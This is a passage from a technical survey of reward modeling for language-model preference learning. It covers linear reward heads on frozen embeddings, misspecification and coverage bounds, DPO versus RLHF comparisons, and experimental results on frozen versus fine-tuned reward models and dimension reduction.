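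Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 0.1, 0 and 1, and their single feature takes the values 0, 0.1 and 0.9. A weight of 1 predicts every reward to within 0.1. If annotators compare only A and B, the fitted weight tends to −1, because B's true reward minus A's is −0.1 and the feature difference is 0.1. The head then ranks C last, and a greedy policy picks A, which has 0.9 less reward than C. The weight of 1 was off by 0.2 on the gap between A and B, and the coverage coefficient of C, measured from A, is 0.9/0.1 = 9. Their product, 1.8, equals the error in the fitted head's estimate of C's reward minus A's, which is −0.9 instead of 0.9.

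Least squares follows this rule in general: approximation error on the data can grow by a factor of up to the coverage coefficient. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, ask how small a learner can make this factor by choosing the data. In their setting, the learner observes rewards directly and each response has a feature vector a. Let G be the average of aaᵀ over the responses the learner tries, and let Δ_a be the error of the best linear approximation at a, with |Δ_a| ≤ ε. Then the error that approximation causes in the prediction for a response with features b is at most

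ε · avg|bᵀG⁻¹a| ≤ ε · √(bᵀG⁻¹b),

where the average is over the responses tried. The square root on the right is a coverage coefficient. A theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz from 1960 says that the best possible choice of responses makes the largest coefficient equal to √d. With about 4d log log d responses, the learner can keep it below √(2d), so the response it finally chooses is within 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best. For d = 2,048, that is 130ε. The guarantee is informative only if the features fit extremely well.

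For some sets of features, a learner must try about half the responses on average to find the best one, even though a linear head can predict every reward to within a small error ε. In high dimensions, there are exponentially many unit vectors that are almost orthogonal to each other. Suppose each response has a different one of these as its feature vector, and one response has a reward of 1 while the others have 0. If θ equals the good response's feature vector, the head predicts 1 for that response and within ε of 0 for the rest. But a learner who doesn't know θ gets almost no information about the good response from trying others. With d = 2,048 and ε = 0.2, this construction allows about 28,000 responses, so the learner must try about 14,000 on average.

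Lattimore and colleagues turn this into a lower bound of ½ · exp((d − 1)ε²/(8δ²)) trials for finding a response within δ of the best. At d = 2,048, this is about 3 × 10²⁷ for δ = 2ε, 14,000 for δ = 5ε, and only 6 for δ = 10ε. The argument comes from *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019), which proved the corresponding result for tasks with many steps. *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation* (2024) describes the same threshold for such tasks, where a moderate number of samples gives an error of order ε√d and improving on that takes exponentially many.

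These are worst cases, and embeddings aren't designed to hide one good response among thousands of unrelated ones. Du and colleagues say that almost all feature extractors give rise to a hard problem in their construction, but the rewards in that problem are chosen to make it hard. Lattimore and colleagues note that the mean squared error on data like the training data is only of order d/n + ε², with no factor of d on the approximation error. A reward head can therefore be accurate on held-out comparisons but inaccurate on the responses a policy learns to produce. Du and colleagues similarly trace the difficulty to a mismatch of distributions, since the agent has no advance information about where its predictions need to be accurate.

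### Whether skipping the reward model avoids the problem

Nika, Mandal and colleagues compare RLHF with DPO when the reward class is linear but does not contain the true reward, in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024). They assume that some linear reward is within ε of the true reward everywhere. Their bound for RLHF is the usual one, which has a √(d/n) term, plus 2ε. For DPO, the added term is the smaller of 2ε and a multiple of β · KL(π_θ*‖π*), where π* is the best policy under the KL penalty and π_θ* is the best one whose log-probabilities are linear in the policy's features. They suggest shrinking β in proportion to 1/√n, so that DPO's added term vanishes as n grows while RLHF's remains.

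Neither half of this comparison is true in general. In the example with responses A, B and C, 2ε is 0.2, but RLHF with unlimited data and a small KL penalty loses about 0.9. Nika and colleagues' proof bounds the distance between the fitted reward and the nearest linear reward with a theorem that requires the annotators' preferences to come from a linear reward. When they don't, the fitted reward tends to the Kullback–Leibler projection, which can be far from the nearest linear reward. In the length example, the linear reward with the smallest worst-case error has a weight of 0 on length, and the projection has a weight of −1.05.

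The conclusion about DPO depends on Nika and colleagues' assumption that the divergence stays bounded as β shrinks. However, β · KL(π_θ*‖π*) is exactly how far the KL-regularized reward of π_θ* falls below that of π*, so it vanishes only if the policy class contains nearly optimal policies. If the policy's log-probabilities are linear in the two features of the length example, the policy must give long answers equally often to both kinds of prompt. DPO then makes the same mistake as the reward head, and β · KL(π_θ*‖π*) approaches 0.44 as β shrinks.

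*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) responds to Nika and colleagues by comparing DPO and RLHF without requiring linear classes. With unlimited data, DPO does at least as well as RLHF if the policy class contains the optimum and the reward class does not contain the true reward. RLHF does at least as well as DPO in the opposite case. If both classes are wrong but express the same rewards, the two methods perform equally well, as in the length example. If both are wrong and one is larger, either method can do better. The paper also shows that when the two methods perform equally well, DPO with comparisons collected during training can outperform both. That would help in the example with A, B and C, where new comparisons could include C, but not in the length example, where the limitation is in the features.

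An experiment tested these predictions with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. The weak reward model was frozen except for its last block and linear head. As predicted, DPO with a fully trained policy did better than RLHF with this reward model. The experiment used three random seeds. The weak reward model learned from a finite dataset, so its errors may not all come from freezing.

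Gopalan and colleagues try to repair DPO directly with a method called AuxDPO. It adds a free reward adjustment for each response in the data, and a penalty steers these adjustments towards directions that would not change the best policy in the class. The adjustments can account for the part of the true reward that the class cannot express. Training Llama 3.1 8B with AuxDPO on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, raised its accuracy on the MMLU-Pro exam questions from 25% to 39%, compared with 27% for ordinary DPO. AuxDPO doesn't change the policy class, so it can't make a policy respond to a distinction missing from its features.

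### Whether an embedding already contains the interaction

The length example may understate what a linear head can express on language-model features. It uses one feature of the response and one of the prompt, and leaves out their product. A transformer's last hidden state is a nonlinear function of both the prompt and the response, so one direction in a 2,048-dimensional embedding could well measure whether an answer is as detailed as the prompt requested. Training on text prediction also favors learning such a feature, because the text after a request for detail usually differs from the text after a quick question. If the embedding has such a direction, "long and requested" is already a linear feature and the head doesn't need the product.

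What a linear head can express depends on how the developer computes the embedding. If the features have the form φ(x, y) = a(x) + b(y), the prompt term a(x) cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The head then ranks any given set of responses in the same order for every prompt, however large the feature dimension d is. Embedding the prompt and response separately and concatenating the two vectors produces features of this form. For the ranking to depend on the prompt, the model has to read the prompt and response together.

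An interaction can also be linear in the embedding but encoded too weakly for the theory to be useful. Suppose the product feature in the length example has the value 0.1 instead of 1 when a prompt asks for detail and the answer is long. The head then needs a weight of about 44 on that feature, which a limit of 2 on the norm of θ would rule out. Raising the limit to 44 would make the worst-case factor 1/γ in Lemma 3.1 at least e⁸⁸, if the analyst computes γ from the limits on θ and the features.

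The published evidence is indirect. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which an effective reward head on frozen features needed only 4.2% to 7.5% of the coordinates. This suggests that pretrained embeddings contain directions closely related to human preferences, but it doesn't show that those directions can represent preferences that change with the prompt.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) gives the reward model the response's length, a toxicity score, an indicator of refusal and the similarity between prompt and response, along with products of these features and the embedding. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, text-only versions of ten models scored below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, a measure of ranking quality on which chance is 0.5. The augmented versions reached up to 0.84. The gain suggests that ordinary embeddings leave out something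 useful, even though the encoders here were adapted to the comparisons and not frozen. But it combines the effects of the four features and their products, so it does not isolate the effect of missing interactions.

A more direct test would present the same short and long answers under two prompts that differ only in whether they ask for detail. Annotators would label both comparisons, and the fitted reward gap between the answers should change sign when their preference does. The test prompts should cover topics absent from the training data, because a head with thousands of weights could otherwise fit each training topic separately.

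Developers could also add products of features to the frozen embedding, refit the head and compare the log loss on new pairs. The problem stays convex, and the linear theory applies with a larger d. In the length example, the product lowers the loss from 0.573 to 0.325. With a 2,048-dimensional embedding and 40,000 comparisons, estimation error would add only about 0.026 to the loss, so a drop of 0.248 would be easy to see. But adding every pairwise product would create about 2.1 million features and multiply the √d term in the error bound by 32. If the loss did not improve, the reason might be a lack of data. A few products chosen in advance, such as length times a measure of how much detail the prompt requests, would therefore make a better test.

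A third test, which needs no new features, is to refit the head after changing the weight given to different kinds of prompt and compare its predictions for the same pairs. If the true reward is linear in the embedding, the predictions should change only by sampling error. In the length example, the predicted preference for the long answer rises from 26% to 58% when the share of prompts asking for detail rises from 20% to 60%.

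## Experiments that compare frozen embeddings with fine-tuned reward models

How much fine-tuning helps depends on whether the pretrained embedding already contains the directions that predict preferences. Sun and colleagues tested this in *Reusing Embeddings* by fitting reward models to frozen Gemma 2B embeddings and fine-tuning the same language model on the same kind of comparisons.

### Gemma 2B, frozen and fine-tuned

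Sun and colleagues took 40,000 prompts for each task from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B each generated ten responses to every prompt, and a stronger reward model labelled the preferences in place of human annotators. The researchers made its labels noisier for responses with similar scores, and set the overall error rate to about 5%, 30%, 40% or 45%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 5% error rate corresponds to a reward gap of 2.9 and a 45% error rate to a gap of 0.2. The training sets had between 500 and 10,000 pairs.

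A three-layer neural network and LightGBM both used the 2,048-dimensional embeddings. The network had 256 hidden units and fewer than 600,000 weights. LightGBM adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before it. With 10,000 samples, LightGBM trained in 8 seconds on a CPU, compared with 28 seconds for the network. Fine-tuning on a GPU took 15 minutes for GPT-2 and 79 minutes for Gemma 2B.

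The frozen embeddings matched fine-tuned Gemma 2B on the harmless task but fell behind it on the helpful task as the labels became more accurate and more numerous. When labels were scarce or noisy, the frozen embeddings did as well as the fine-tuned models or better. They beat fine-tuned GPT-2 in every setting, and their results varied less from run to run.

The effect of label noise makes sense, because a model that can change its features can also fit them to errors. If errors were equally likely on every pair, 10,000 labels with a 45% error rate would carry about as much information as 100 labels with a 5% error rate, which is very little for adjusting a two-billion-parameter network. The difference between the tasks is harder to explain. Perhaps harmlessness depends largely on whether a response refuses, which an embedding probably encodes, while helpfulness depends on how well the details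 fit the request.

Neither of the models that used frozen embeddings was linear. The neural network fell short on the helpful task, which suggests that a linear head would too, since a neural network can closely approximate any linear head, unless the network's extra weights caused overfitting at this sample size. The network succeeded on the harmless task, but this is weaker evidence about linear heads because it may have relied on nonlinear combinations of the features. The labels also came from a reward model, and human judgments may be harder to predict from an embedding.

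### A linear head on human preferences

Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, fitted a linear head to human labels using features from a frozen Ouro-2.6B-Thinking model, which runs its 48 layers four times for each token. Kirin averaged the model's final hidden states over the last 384 tokens of each dialogue to get 2,048 features, then fitted a logistic regression without an intercept to the feature differences. This is the maximum likelihood estimate that the theory analyzes, except that it uses a small penalty on ‖θ‖² instead of a limit on the norm.

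With 32,000 training pairs from the Anthropic data, the linear head scored the preferred reply higher in 61.5% of 8,000 held-out pairs. Always choosing the longer reply gave 51.8%. A small neural network that scored each reply separately reached 64.9%. Part of its advantage came from using only the top 512 principal components of the features, since a linear head on the same components reached 62.5%. The nonlinearity itself therefore added about 2.3 points (95% interval 1.5 to 3.1).

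Estimation error probably accounts for some of the linear head's weakness. By the large-sample rule d/(2n), fitting 2,048 weights to 32,000 pairs adds about 0.032 to the log loss. A model that assigned 61.5% probability to each of its choices, and was right that often, would improve on coin flipping by only 0.027, so the estimation error is about as large as the signal the head captured. Joining the hidden states from all four passes, for 8,192 features, gave 60.6% accuracy. This drop is consistent with the explanation but was within the margin of error.

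Kirin's earlier versions reported very different numbers. The first reported 84.5% accuracy for a linear head because its data included both z and −z for each pair, and a random split often put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Since θᵀ(−z) = −θᵀz, a head that classified the training example correctly also classified its negation correctly. The second version reported 56.5%. It cut long dialogues at the end, which made the two inputs identical in 649 of the 8,000 test pairs, and it counted these ties as errors. Counting them as half correct raises the figure to 60.6%.

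A separate nonlinear evaluator scored 94.9% when the preferred reply always came first and 19.2% when it came second. With both orders averaged, its accuracy was 64.7%. A linear head without an intercept can't have this bias, because swapping the replies only changes the sign of the score.

### Linear heads on reward benchmarks

Reward benchmarks measure how often a model ranks the better of two responses higher. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested strictly linear heads on two such benchmarks for models that read images and text. They froze several sizes of Qwen3-VL, averaged the hidden states over the response tokens, and trained only the head, which had 2,048 weights for the smallest model.

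The training comparisons required no human preference labels. Each one paired a caption from the web with an altered copy that, for example, changed a red fence to a blue one. The head was trained with a Bradley–Terry loss to score the original higher. The table compares the results with those of GPT-4o.

| Model | Layer used | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 4 below the top | 70.8% | 66.9% |
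| Qwen3-VL 4B | 6 below the top | 72.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 12 below the top | 65.9% | 68.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 12 below the top | 73.3% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o as judge | | 72.8% | 65.8% |

Li and colleagues used Multimodal RewardBench to choose the layers, so VL-RewardBench is the fairer test. On a third benchmark, the 32B model itself was right 64.6% of the time when asked to judge pairs of responses, compared with 59.9% for the linear head. This suggests that the linear heads missed information the frozen model had.

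The 8B model's low score on Multimodal RewardBench comes from one category, safety and bias, where its head scored 19% and the 2B model's head scored 99.8%. Li and colleagues attribute both scores to response length, which the two heads weighted in opposite directions. Two thirds of the training pairs had captions of equal length, and in the rest the altered caption was only about 5% shorter. The training pairs therefore barely constrained the weight on length, but scores in the safety and bias category depended on it. This is the same kind of coverage failure as in the four-action example, and accuracy on held-out caption pairs would not reveal it.

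The benefit of fine-tuning again depended on the comparison data. On the altered captions, the reward head on frozen features matched a fully fine-tuned model. But on 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, a curated preference dataset, unfreezing the language model raised accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench by 11 points, to 61.3%.

Li and colleagues also trained two heads on separate parts of the caption data, one on alterations that an image–text matching model could easily detect and the other on those it could not. The heads differed by only 0.6 points on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, but on VL-RewardBench one was 6.4 points better at judging hallucinations and the other 6.6 points better at judging reasoning. Heads with similar overall accuracy can therefore have learned very different rewards.

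### Choosing the best of several answers

In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks one. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, by Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), introduces SWIFT, a small reward model that uses the hidden states the language model produced while writing. For each token t, SWIFT joins the hidden states from every layer into one long vector and computes two linear functions of it, a token reward r_t and a number whose sigmoid is the weight g_t. The score of the answer is

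R = Σ g_t r_t / Σ g_t.

SWIFT would be a linear head on the average hidden state if all the weights were equal, but it is slightly nonlinear because the weights depend on the hidden states. It has about 270,000 parameters for Llama 3.1 8B. Guo and colleagues trained it on 6,000 questions per dataset, with eight answers per question, and labeled each answer correct or incorrect instead of collecting comparisons.

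On the MATH dataset, Llama 3.1 8B answered 47.2% of questions correctly with one attempt. Choosing among 64 attempts with SWIFT raised this to 62.6%, while the best of six published reward models reached 53.4%. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned one of the six, Eurus-7B, on the answers used to train SWIFT, and it reached 50.2%. SWIFT's advantage over the fine-tuned Eurus-7B was much smaller on GSM8K, a set of easier problems, where they averaged 89.0% and 88.4% across three language models.

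This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing. SWIFT used the internal states of the model that wrote the answer, which may reflect that model's uncertainty, whereas Eurus-7B used only the text. Eurus-7B was also only lightly fine-tuned, with rank-4 adapters. SWIFT shows that a small head on frozen states can be enough to recognize a particular model's correct answers, but a developer must train a new head for each language model.

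Li and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy did not predict how well their heads selected answers. On questions where the generating model was often confidently wrong, the 2B head beat the 8B head by 3.6 points, although the 2B head scored lower on VL-RewardBench. The 2B head's advantage over a training-free method that scored answers by their likelihood was not statistically significant.

They then trained a new head on the generating models' own answers, which automatic checks had sorted into right and wrong. The captions this head selected were 5.1 percentage points less likely to mention an object missing from the image than the models' default captions. Its VL-RewardBench accuracy was only 61.5%, below that of the caption-trained heads. The same automatic check supplied the caption labels and measured the improvement, so the result applies only to mentions of missing objects, not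 to accuracy in general. Still, it fits the theory, in which a head is reliable for responses like those in its training comparisons.

### Layer, pooling and base model

In Li and colleagues' experiments, the last hidden state, which the theory usually takes as φ, was never the best choice. For the 4B model, taking φ from six layers lower raised accuracy on the main categories by 5.8 points. Changing the loss, the amount of data or the training schedule moved the benchmark score by at most 1.4 points. The choice among 540 combinations of learning rate, reward scale and weight decay made almost no difference, as expected for a convex problem. Trying every layer, like choosing among several frozen models, adds little statistical error.

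The choice of layer may matter less for other tasks. Guo and colleagues trained a purely linear classifier to predict whether Llama 3.1 8B had solved a MATH problem, and its accuracy was about 80% at every layer. Limiting SWIFT to four layers lowered its average accuracy on three mathematics datasets by only 0.1 points.

Pooling, which turns the token states into one vector, also affects what information the head can use. With last-token pooling, the head relies on a single state as a summary of the whole text, while averaging weights every token equally. If the average includes the prompt, as Kirin's does, the prompt's contribution does not cancel exactly between responses of different lengths. Li and colleagues average over only the response tokens, but those tokens' states still depend on the prompt. SWIFT learns how much weight to give each token, which outperformed equal weighting in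 Guo and colleagues' tests.

The choice of language model can matter as much as the choice of layer. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models with up to about 10 billion parameters and tested them on the text benchmark RewardBench. Replacing a Llama 3 model with the best model of similar size improved the score by 3% to 14%.

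The base model's earlier training also affected the results. Reward models built on the original Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.9, and those built on a version fine-tuned to follow instructions scored 84.2. Further preference training before the reward-model stage lowered the score by 3% to 5%. These experiments trained the whole network, so they don't test frozen features directly. But a linear head can't change the frozen features it receives, so its performance probably depends on the base model at least as much as that of a fully trained reward model.

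Huo and colleagues trained linear classifiers on frozen features to predict six attributes of a response, such as harmlessness, correctness and verbosity. Average accuracy on the easier version of the test ranged from 68.5% for Mistral 7B to 75.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, both instruction-tuned but not trained as reward models. A reward model built from that Llama model reached 79.6%, so preference training had made these attributes easier to read from the hidden states. But the classifiers trained for only about 100 steps at a low learning rate and may not have reached the minimum of their convex loss. Some of the 4.4-point gain could therefore reflect how quickly the classifiers trained rather than what the features contained.

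Pan's *Tiny Reward Models* freezes some layers of models with about 400 million parameters and also uses low-rank adapters and special prompts. These models rival ones more than 175 times as large on reasoning and safety preferences. Because the three methods are used together, the result can't be attributed to freezing alone.

### Why a linear head differs from a reward based on token probabilities

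DPO computes its reward from the policy's token probabilities relative to those of the starting model, without a separate head. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) ask why such rewards often rank new responses less accurately than a linear head trained on the same data, starting from the same language model.

Their theory freezes the hidden states. For a linear head, one gradient step of size η on a comparison changes the reward of any other response by

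η · σ(−θᵀz) · φ(x̄, ȳ)ᵀz,

where z is the preferred response's features minus the other's, and φ(x̄, ȳ) is the embedding of the response whose reward changes. Only the embeddings matter. If a paraphrase has nearly the same embedding as the original, its reward changes by nearly the same amount, even if the two have no words in common.

Token probabilities behave differently. Suppose each response is a single token. With frozen hidden states, the model's log-probability for token y is

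log π(y|x) = U_yᵀh(x) − log Z(x),

where h(x) is the hidden state after the prompt, U_y is a trainable vector for that token, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The last term is the same for every response and cancels in a comparison. A comparison of y₁ with y₀ therefore changes only the vectors for those two tokens. If neither of two other tokens appears in the training data, their reward gap stays at its initial value of zero, however long training continues. The accuracy on such pairs is 50%, with ties counted as half correct.

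One can also see this as a coverage problem. The token-based reward is linear in fixed features too, but it has a separate block of weights for each token, so the data covariance is zero in the blocks for tokens that never appear. By contrast, a linear head uses the same weights for every response.

Razin and colleagues also prove that, if some linear head ranks all the training pairs correctly, gradient descent on the head converges in direction to the separator with the widest margin. After enough training, the head correctly ranks every new pair that this separator ranks correctly, and how many pairs that is depends on the embedding.

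Razin and colleagues trained the whole network, so their experiments test the explanation outside the theorem's assumptions. In one experiment, models learned to prefer statements of agreement over statements of disagreement. The linear-head and token-based models both ranked the original statements perfectly. On paraphrases, the linear-head models remained perfect, but the token-based models' accuracy fell to about 2%. Training had pushed the token-based models' rewards for the paraphrases in the wrong direction, which the theory allows when similar responses use different tokens.

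They also trained both kinds of reward model from six language models with one to eight billion parameters. The table gives average accuracies.

| Training data | Test data | Linear head | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
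| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The linear head was better when the wording changed but the subject did not. After training on chat, it was about 10 points worse on mathematics and code, which the theory doesn't explain. A linear head's advantage in robustness therefore depends on whether the embedding places the new responses near relevant training examples.

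Razin and colleagues tested a rival explanation, that token-based rewards are harder to learn because the model must also learn to write good responses. They used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. The token-based model distinguished correct from incorrect cycles 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the linear-head model, but it could not generate any correct cycles.

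### When fine-tuning damages the features

Fine-tuning can also make good features worse. Kumar and colleagues showed in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) that fine-tuned image classifiers could do better than linear heads on frozen features when tested on familiar data, but worse on data from a different distribution. Fine-tuning starts with a random head, and while the head is still poor, its gradients change the features of the training examples. Features in directions that the training data don't cover change much less, so the final head doesn't fit them. To reduce this problem, Kumar and colleagues first trained the head on frozen features and then fine-tuned the whole network.

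Something similar may happen in reward models. In Huo and colleagues' tests, two preference-trained models, UltraRM-13B and RM-Gemma-2B, each scored 54.5% on harmlessness, while the five language models not trained as reward models scored between 68.6% and 80.4%. The identical scores suggest that both classifiers gave every response the same label. Both reward models did better than the other five on helpfulness, so their training may have strengthened information about helpfulness at the expense of information about harmlessness. But Huo and colleagues did not test the language models these two were built from, so the harmlessness information may have been weak from the start.

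## Reducing the dimension below that of the embedding

Kirin's linear head predicted human choices slightly better from 512 principal components, the directions along which the features vary most, than from all 2,048 features. By the rule d/(2n), dropping 1,536 features lowers the estimation error on 32,000 pairs by 0.024 in log loss, so dropping them helps whenever they would have improved the predictions by less than that. The estimation error is larger when fitting a head to one person, who rarely labels more than a few hundred pairs. Several methods published in 2025 therefore fit fewer parameters than the embedding has coordinates. They differ mainly in their rule for selecting which directions to keep.

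### Rewards that use few coordinates

Suppose only k of the d weights in θ* are nonzero, but we don't know which. In *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) prove that the mean squared error in reward gaps over the compared pairs can then shrink as k·log(d/k)/n instead of d/n, and that no estimator can improve on this order. For k = 20 and d = 2,048, k·log(d/k) is about 93, which is about 22 times smaller than d.

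The logarithm appears in the bound because the coordinates are unknown. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁷ ways to choose 20 coordinates from 2,048. For any one choice, the earlier proof works with 20 in place of d. To cover all the choices at once, the proof must divide the allowed failure probability by the number of choices, which adds the logarithm of that number, about 110. Finding the coordinates therefore adds more to the bound than fitting their weights does.

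In the running example with 40,000 comparisons, replacing 2,048 with 93 lowers the error bound from 13 to 2.7, which is below the largest possible error of 8. The published constants give a weaker bound. If reward gaps lie within ±1, setting C = 1 gives a bound of 0.25, but the theorem of Yao and colleagues gives about 1.8, close to the largest possible error of 2.

The estimator that achieves this rate minimizes the loss over all weight vectors with at most k nonzero entries, which in general requires searching through subsets of k features. A practical substitute adds the ℓ₁ penalty β·Σ|θⱼ| to the loss, which keeps the problem convex and sets many weights to exactly zero. Without further assumptions, however, the guaranteed squared error is only of order √(k·log d/n). At n = 40,000 this is 0.062, slightly worse than the 0.051 from d/n.

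A better rate, k·log d/n, or 0.004 here, requires a restricted eigenvalue condition, which says that any weight vector concentrated on k or fewer coordinates must produce a mean squared reward gap of at least half its own squared length. Embeddings with nearly duplicate coordinates violate this condition. Applying it to each coordinate separately and summing also shows that the average squared length of the feature differences must be at least d/2, or 1,024, although the theorem treats their maximum length as a constant.

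Yao and colleagues tested the ℓ₁ penalty on frozen 2,048-dimensional features from Llama 3.2 1B. It raised test accuracy by at least 3% on two sets of human preferences. The fitted heads kept 4.2% to 4.5% of their weights with 800 comparisons and 7.2% to 7.5% with 3,200 (the percentages that Shi and colleagues cite). The number of nonzero weights therefore grew from about 90 to about 150, partly because the penalty shrinks as n grows. With k = 150, k·log(d/k) is about 390, which is a fivefold reduction from d = 2,048 rather than a 22-fold one.

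It isn't clear that sparsity produced the gain in accuracy, because the baseline had no penalty. Even at 3,200 comparisons, d/n is 0.64, and when d/n is above 1/2, a linear head on Gaussian features can almost certainly fit coin-flip labels. So almost any penalty might have helped, including one on ‖θ‖². Shi and colleagues use the sparse rate to prove that learning a reward can take far less data than DPO, but they assume that real rewards are sparse and don't measure whether they are.

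### Directions from a sparse autoencoder

Sparsity depends on the coordinate system. Rotating the embedding does not change the predictions of ordinary logistic regression, but it can turn a weight vector with one nonzero entry into one with 2,048. Nothing guarantees that the reward weights are sparse in the coordinates of the hidden state.

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to choose directions in the hidden state. The autoencoder encodes a hidden state as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given text, and reconstructs it as a weighted sum of fixed directions, one per active feature. SparseRM counts how often each feature is active for preferred and for rejected responses, then keeps the 128 features most strongly associated with preferred responses and the 128 most strongly associated with rejected ones. The inner products of the hidden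 state with these features' directions give 256 numbers per response, compared with the 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B's hidden state. A small network computes a reward from the 256 numbers.

Training used about 1,000 pairs for each task. The table gives the percentage of test pairs ranked correctly.

| Input to the reward network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
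| 256 selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Activations of the selected features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |

The reduction lowers accuracy by almost nothing and does not improve it. Random directions come within 3 points of the selected ones, so nearly any projection of this size keeps most of the information the network uses. This may be because random projections roughly preserve distances between vectors.

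The dimension in the theory's sense is also not 256, because the reward network has 512 hidden units and about 132,000 weights, 37 times as many as a linear head on the whole hidden state. A linear head on the 256 numbers would fit the theory better, though the labels would still have influenced the choice of directions. If the autoencoder has 16,384 features, allowing for every possible choice of 256 adds about 1,300 to the 256, for a total of less than half the hidden state's 3,584 dimensions.

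In a second task, SparseRM filtered the pairs used to train a language model with DPO. The resulting models scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher than models trained on pairs filtered using the whole hidden state. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to SparseRM's directions, which they say change less between the training pairs and newly generated text. With roughly 1,000 test examples, though, a difference of one point is within sampling error.

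### Effective dimension

A ridge penalty, (λ/2)‖θ‖², lowers the dimension without discarding any direction. It shrinks the weight in a direction with eigenvalue μ to roughly μ/(μ + λ) of its unpenalized value. At λ = 0.0001, a direction with μ = 0.01 keeps about 99% of its weight and one with μ = 0.000001 keeps about 1%. The sum of these fractions over all directions is the effective dimension, d_eff(λ).

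The proof of Lemma 3.1 contains the same sum and replaces it with its upper bound, d. When a few eigenvalues are large and the rest are tiny, the sum is far smaller than d. With the eigenvalues 1/i² and λ = 0.0001 used earlier, the sum is 152 instead of 2,048, which lowers the lemma's bound in the running example from 13 to 3.5. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) makes the same substitution in a bound for repeated rounds of language-model alignment. The effective dimension grows only as log(1/λ) if the eigenvalues decay exponentially, and as λ^(−1/p) if they decay as i⁻ᵖ.

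Marteau-Ferey, Ostrovskii and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Least-Squares*, give the corresponding theorem for logistic regression. There the eigenvalues are those of the expected Hessian at θ*, that is, of the data covariance with each pair weighted by the sigmoid's slope. With high probability, the excess log loss is at most a constant times

Bias² + d_eff(λ)/n.

The bias comes from shrinking weights that should be large. The result does not depend on the number of features d, so it holds even for infinitely many features. With no assumptions about eigenvalues or weights, the best λ gives a rate of n^(−1/2). If the eigenvalues decay as 1/i² and the weights are small in the low-eigenvalue directions, the rate can be as fast as n^(−4/5).

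The theorem requires n to be at least a constant times d_eff(λ)/λ. At λ = 0.0001 this is about 1.5 million comparisons, even with the constant set to 1. For n = 40,000, λ would have to be about 0.0012, which lowers the effective dimension to about 44 and raises the bias.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, report an experiment suggesting that preference data behave as if their dimension were low. They split 941 people from Community Alignment, a five-country preference dataset, into two halves and fitted a shared reward direction to each half, using 4,096-dimensional features from a frozen reward model. The cosine between the two directions was only 0.37, yet their scores on held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.92, and they predicted the second half's choices about equally well. The directions must differ mostly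 along dimensions in which the compared responses hardly vary. This difference is harmless for predicting choices between similar pairs, but the two directions could give quite different rewards to a policy that produces responses outside the range of those compared.

### Principal components as reward heads

Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the K directions with the largest eigenvalues and drops the rest. No other K directions retain more of the variance, and *From Weights to Words* (2026) uses PCA as the upper bound when judging other bases for preferences.

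Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, took 550,000 preference pairs, subtracted the embedding of each rejected response from that of the preferred one, and used each principal component of the differences as a linear reward head. They kept 100 heads, from embeddings of 2,048 dimensions or more. To adapt to a new kind of preference, they weight each head in proportion to exp(−loss), where the loss is measured on a handful of labeled examples. A head with a loss of 0.5 gets only about 1.5 times the weight of a head with a loss of 0.9. This rule is much more rigid than fitting 100 free weights, but five examples would be far too few to fit that many.

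The table compares the result with a single trained head and with the better of Luo and colleagues' random-head baselines. Adaptation used 5 examples for each preference in RPR, such as humor or scientific rigor, and 15 for each category in RewardBench.

| Frozen model | Test | Single head | Random heads | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-RM | RPR | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| Gemma-2B-RM | RewardBench | 73.3% | 78.7% | 81.4% |
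| Llama3-8B-RM | RPR | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |
| Llama3-8B-RM | RewardBench | 87.1% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | RPR | 74.6% | 63.0% | 79.6% |
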